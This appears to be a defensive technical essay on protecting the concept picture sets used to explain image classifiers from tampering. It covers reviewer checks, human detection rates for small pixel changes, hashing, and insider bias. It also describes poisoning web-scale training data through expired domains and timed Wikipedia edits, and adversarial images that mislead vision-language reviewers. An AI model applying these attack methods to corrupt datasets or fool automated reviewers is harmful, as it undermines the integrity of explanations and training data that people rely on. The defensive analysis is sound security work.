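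Adding reviewers reduces careless mistakes but not mistakes that all of them would make. Northcutt and colleagues found cases where all five workers agreed on a correction that was wrong. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the viper. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Knowing where a picture came from can therefore also help identify what it shows.

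Reviewers also disagree when the concept is vague. For 598 of the 2,916 rejected ImageNet labels, the five workers reached no majority on what the label should be. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one in ten questions in POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, has a wrong or ambiguous answer. One such question is whether a picture shows a dining table when plates hide most of it.

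Writing a definition in advance helps less than one might expect. Volkov and colleagues thought their initial guidelines were complete, but had to revise them repeatedly as annotators asked whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. When they first asked annotators to label every visible object, the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

Reviewers checking pictures of stripes might disagree about tartan or a shirt with a single band. They should judge the pictures independently and list the disputed ones. Dropping all of these would leave only the most obvious stripes, so reviewers should compute the score both with and without them. If the two scores differ a lot, the result depends on how "striped" is defined. An attacker can exploit this vagueness by inserting borderline pictures, since reviewers will probably treat disputes over them as honest disagreements.

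### Vision-language models as reviewers

Models that describe pictures in words can now do much of the content review. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models' descriptions were on par with the top-ranked human ones. These models are attractive because they save labour. *AutoVDC* (2025) points out that earlier error detectors flag suspicious labels, but people still have to confirm each one.

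Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone does better than crowd workers without substantial training or expertise, and that people working with a model do better than either. Part of their evidence comes from Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. In that study, annotators re-examined pictures on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had disagreed with trained annotators. They saw labels from several sources without knowing which came from the model, and in about half the cases they adopted the model's label or added it to their own. Hiding the source is sensible because reviewers may otherwise defer to the model. Kisel and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy depends on how many pictures it receives at once and in what order, so a defender should fix and record both.

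Models are less dependable when someone has altered the pixels. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows that small changes to an image can make current commercial models describe a different picture. If the model no longer reported stripes, the defender would at least get a warning. But an attacker who expects an automated reviewer can try to alter the image so that the model still reports them.

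### How well people notice small changes

Two studies tested whether people notice attacks that, like token pushing, change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and their results were very different.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered and unaltered bird photographs, then asked them to judge 50 more. They detected over 80 percent of the pictures with changes of up to 8 steps and a majority of those with up to 4, but almost always missed changes of 1 step. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes a test with 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures. Although the participants knew they were looking for alterations, they flagged only 27 percent of the altered pictures at 8 steps and 42 percent at 16.

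The type of attack probably explains much of the gap. In another test from the second study, ten people saw 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16 steps, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84 percent of the pictures from one attack but about 30 percent from each of two others.

How noticeable the changes are also depends on where they are in the picture. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), changes of 4 steps are visible in flat areas such as sea or sky, while changes of up to about 14 steps are very hard to notice if a program concentrates them in textured areas. Stripes are a texture, so striped pictures may be good places to hide changes.

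No published study seems to have tested reviewers on token pushing itself. If the lower detection rate applies, a reviewer will miss most of the altered pictures but may still notice that something is wrong with the set. Participants in that study also flagged about 7 percent of the unaltered pictures. At these rates, a reviewer would flag three or four pictures in a clean set of 50, and about 14 if an attacker had altered all 50. Flagging that many is a good reason to reject the whole set, since removing only the flagged pictures would leave 36 altered ones. If the attacker had altered just five, the reviewer would flag four or five on average, which is hard to distinguish from a clean set. This calculation assumes that people judge just as well without unaltered pictures to compare with, which may not be true.

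*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) tested an attack that hides a second picture in an image file, where it appears only when software shrinks the image. Only 2 of 78 viewers noticed the attack, while 37 percent wrongly marked unaltered pictures as attacked. A reviewer who is only asked whether a picture shows stripes will probably do much worse. Most networks receive shrunken pictures, so reviewers should look at each picture both at full size and at the size the network receives.

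People are better at spotting altered pictures when they can compare them with the originals. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), computer science students filled in 1,526 questionnaires about altered pictures. They detected 62 percent of the noise-like alterations designed to fool classifiers when they saw the original alongside, and 49 percent when they saw only other pictures from the same collection. A program that subtracts one file from the other finds every difference, however small. But the defender has to get the original from a source the attacker couldn't access, and ordinary resizing or compression also produces differences.

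### What the pictures have in common

To judge composition, a reviewer has to see the whole set at once, next to the non-concept set. A striped towel by the sea is a perfectly good example of stripes, and the problem appears only when many of the pictures show the sea. With the difference of means, a shared feature changes the concept vector by roughly

(share of concept pictures with the feature − share of non-concept pictures with it) × average effect of the feature on the activation

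If 14 of 50 striped pictures and 2 of 50 random pictures show the sea, the first factor is 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24. The vector then includes about a quarter of the change that the sea causes in the activation. Replacing 12 of the 48 random pictures without the sea with seaside pictures would bring this factor to zero and keep all the striped pictures.

Reviewers can count the subjects, backgrounds, positions, borders, lettering and differences in image quality in the concept set. They should do the same for the non-concept set. In the plaster example, they would notice that every non-concept picture shows a ruler or an ink mark. They will miss any shared feature they don't think to count.

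### Fixing the approved version

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel value in the file gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A defender can use hashes as follows:

1. Record where each picture came from, when, who selected it and from how many candidates.
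2. Save the exact files that the reviewers approved, for both the concept set and the non-concept set.
3. Compute a hash for each file and put the hashes in a list with the labels. Then hash the list itself, so that a missing or added file also changes the result.
4. Have the approvers sign the list digitally, which lets anyone check who approved it.
5. Let as few people as possible change the stored files, and keep the signed list where those people can't edit it.
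6. Before each use, check the hashes and recompute the concept vector from the approved copy.

The last step also protects against a tampered vector file, because a vector computed earlier may have been altered even if the pictures it came from are intact.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can replace pictures in a collection that has no fixed copy. Many large collections consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01 percent of the pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million. If the maintainers publish hashes, users can detect replaced pictures by checking their downloads against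 them. Two of the ten collections in the study already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them didn't verify the files.

Strict checking also rejects many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, and either changes the hash. Concept sets are small enough that their maintainers can avoid this problem by distributing the files directly, if copyright allows.

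Perceptual hashes are designed to stay nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly, so a check based on them would accept most resized copies. Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can design a harmful picture with a matching hash. Token pushing might not need that effort. It uses projected gradient descent, an optimisation procedure, and when *Hide and Seek* tested an ordinary attack that uses the same procedure, a common perceptual hash changed by only 1.6 bits on average.

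A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file hasn't changed since approval, but not that the approved file was clean. Another attack in the study by Carlini and colleagues exploits this gap. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker can predict when the software will copy each one. By editing articles just before that moment, an attacker could have put false text into an estimated 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot. Even if editors soon corrected the live articles, the snapshot would keep the false text, and its hash would still match.

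The researchers suggest holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. They estimate that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. A similar delay before approving a concept set would give people time to report visible problems, but it would not help them find changes they cannot see.

### One review of 50 striped pictures

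Suppose an analyst collects 30 striped pictures from a public collection and 20 from a contractor, and four things go wrong:

- Two of the public pictures show spotted cloth.
- Fourteen of the contractor's pictures show the sea.
- The contractor applied token pushing to all 20 pictures before delivering them.
- A week after approval, someone replaces one of the public pictures on the server.

| Step | What it would find | What it would miss |
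|---|---|---|
| Ask both sources for records and originals | A contractor who can't supply them | Convincing false records |
| Two people check each picture for stripes | The spotted cloth | The altered pixels, because the stripes are still visible |
| Lay out the whole set beside the non-concept set | The seaside pictures | The altered pixels |
| Look for signs of alteration | Between 5 and 16 of the 20 altered pictures, at the rates in the two studies | The other altered pictures |
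| Subtract the originals from the delivered files | All 20 altered pictures, if the originals are genuine | Changes that are also in the supposed originals |
| Compare the vectors from the two sources | Probably a difference | Whether the sea or the altered pixels caused it |
| Check the hashes before use | The replaced file | Anything the reviewers approved by mistake |

The analyst should add seaside pictures to the contractor's non-concept set before deciding whether to insist on the originals, because after that the sea can no longer explain much of the difference between the two vectors. If a large difference remains, the analyst has a good reason to insist. If the contractor refuses, the analyst can drop all 20 pictures and continue with 28, though the vector will be noisier.

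Reviewing one concept this way takes little time. The students in *Hide and Seek* took a median of 91 seconds to compare 20 pairs of pictures, so 50 pairs would take just under four minutes. If two reviewers each checked all 1,000 concepts in a shared library at that speed, they would need about 126 hours in total. Medical concepts would also require specialists.

Steering data takes longer to review because somebody has to read it. Reviewing the 1,000 pairs that Anderson and colleagues used for each behaviour would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds per pair. The researchers note that people often generate such data automatically and haven't always reviewed or protected it carefully.

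### When the person choosing the examples is the attacker

These checks offer little protection against an insider who chooses genuine pictures for their effect on the score. The contractor could have collected 400 unaltered pictures of stripes and delivered the 20 that gave the lowest zebra score. Each picture would show stripes, the selection might have no visible pattern, and the hashes would match. The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose also assume that the people who maintain a collection are honest.

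The defender can limit the insider's choice by splitting the work between two people. The first writes the definition and collects 400 candidates for the concept set, along with a pool for the non-concept set. The second hashes both lists, then draws the examples using a random number that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the result of a public lottery held after the hashing. The second person also keeps the rejected candidates so that an auditor can repeat the draw or make a new one.

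This prevents the insider from trying many selections and reporting the best, but the insider can still bias the pool. A pool of 400 pictures of striped wallpaper would give a poor set even if someone draws from it fairly. Reviewers need to check the pool's composition too. Whoever benefits from a particular result shouldn't decide what counts as a suitable contrast.

### Defining a concept with words

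Another proposal is to replace the example pictures with a text description. Models such as CLIP turn both text and pictures into activations in a shared space. An analyst can get a concept vector for stripes by subtracting the activation for "an object" from the activation for "a striped object". For a network that doesn't share this space, the analyst also needs a translation, learned from data, between the network's activations and those in the shared space.

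Defining a concept with words instead of pictures removes the attack on concept pictures, because there are no picture files to alter or mislabel and no set of photographs that might share a background. The analyst can publish the exact words, and any reader can try different ones.

But the explanation then depends on the model that connects text to pictures, and on that model's training data. Such models learn from large collections of captioned pictures like LAION-400M. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier attacks on uncurated collections often needed to manipulate no more than 0.01 percent of the data, which would be about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. Those attackers could also change captions, whereas someone who buys an expired domain name controls only the pictures. The researchers knew of no real attack on such a collection.

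A text-image model that nobody has tampered with can also mix concepts. If many of the training pictures with "striped" in the caption show zebras, the text vector may point partly towards zebras, and TCAV would then overstate how much stripes matter for the zebra class. A reviewer can look through 50 example pictures and notice the zebras, but cannot look through the 400 million pictures used to train the model.

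Choosing the words and the model also gives an insider new ways to manipulate the explanation. Kisel and colleagues found that the choice of text encoder, the part of the model that processes words, substantially affects accuracy when a program matches descriptions to classes. Trying 100 phrasings of "striped" takes far less work than assembling 100 sets of pictures. Averaging over a list of phrasings fixed in advance would limit an insider's ability to pick whichever phrasing gives the result they want.

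A text vector is more useful alongside pictures than as a replacement for them. Someone who tampers with 50 pictures of stripes probably can't also tamper with a widely used text encoder, so the text and picture vectors for stripes would disagree more than they do for other concepts. That disagreement could expose the attack.
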